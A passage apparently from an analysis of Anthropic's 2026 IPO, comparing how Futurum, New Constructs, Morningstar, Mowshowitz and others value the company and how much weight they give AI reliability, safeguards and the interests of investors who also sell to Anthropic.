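Few investment analyses give reliability much weight. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* comes closest, listing reliability with security and business value as a challenge for adoption. Futurum is an analyst firm, and firms that advise buyers benefit when buyers are unsure which supplier to trust. Marcus links unreliability to poor returns more directly, and he has built a public reputation on that view.

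The most extreme bearish valuation has less to do with errors. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion when investors were discussing $2 trillion, and called the listing the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026". Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports the valuation alongside Anthropic's revenue and losses but doesn't mention error rates. New Constructs sells its research to investors, so it may benefit from the attention a striking number attracts.

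Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* is more measured. It calculates that a $2 trillion valuation would have been about 31 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in July. It also advises investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents and to ask whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit sales. A developer that makes its model more cautious can lose some customers who preferred the bolder version, and simple bullish forecasts leave out that lost revenue.

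Mowshowitz reads the prospectus more optimistically. He cites positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, expects growth to pick up again after the weak third quarter, and attributes the half-year's $80.7 billion net loss to the effect of the rising share value on convertible notes. The accounts show an operating loss of only $693 million for that period, which supports his explanation of the net loss. His case depends on growth and cash flow, and it would hold even if hallucination rates didn't improve, as long as customers kept finding tasks whose results they could check.

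Many investors who back the bullish view also sell to the company they are investing in. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and three other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, and several of them supply its chips or computing power. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the share sale and earn fees from it. Chip makers could gain from errors, because they would sell more chips if developers needed extra computing to check every answer. They would lose mainly if customers decided that even checked answers weren't worth the price.
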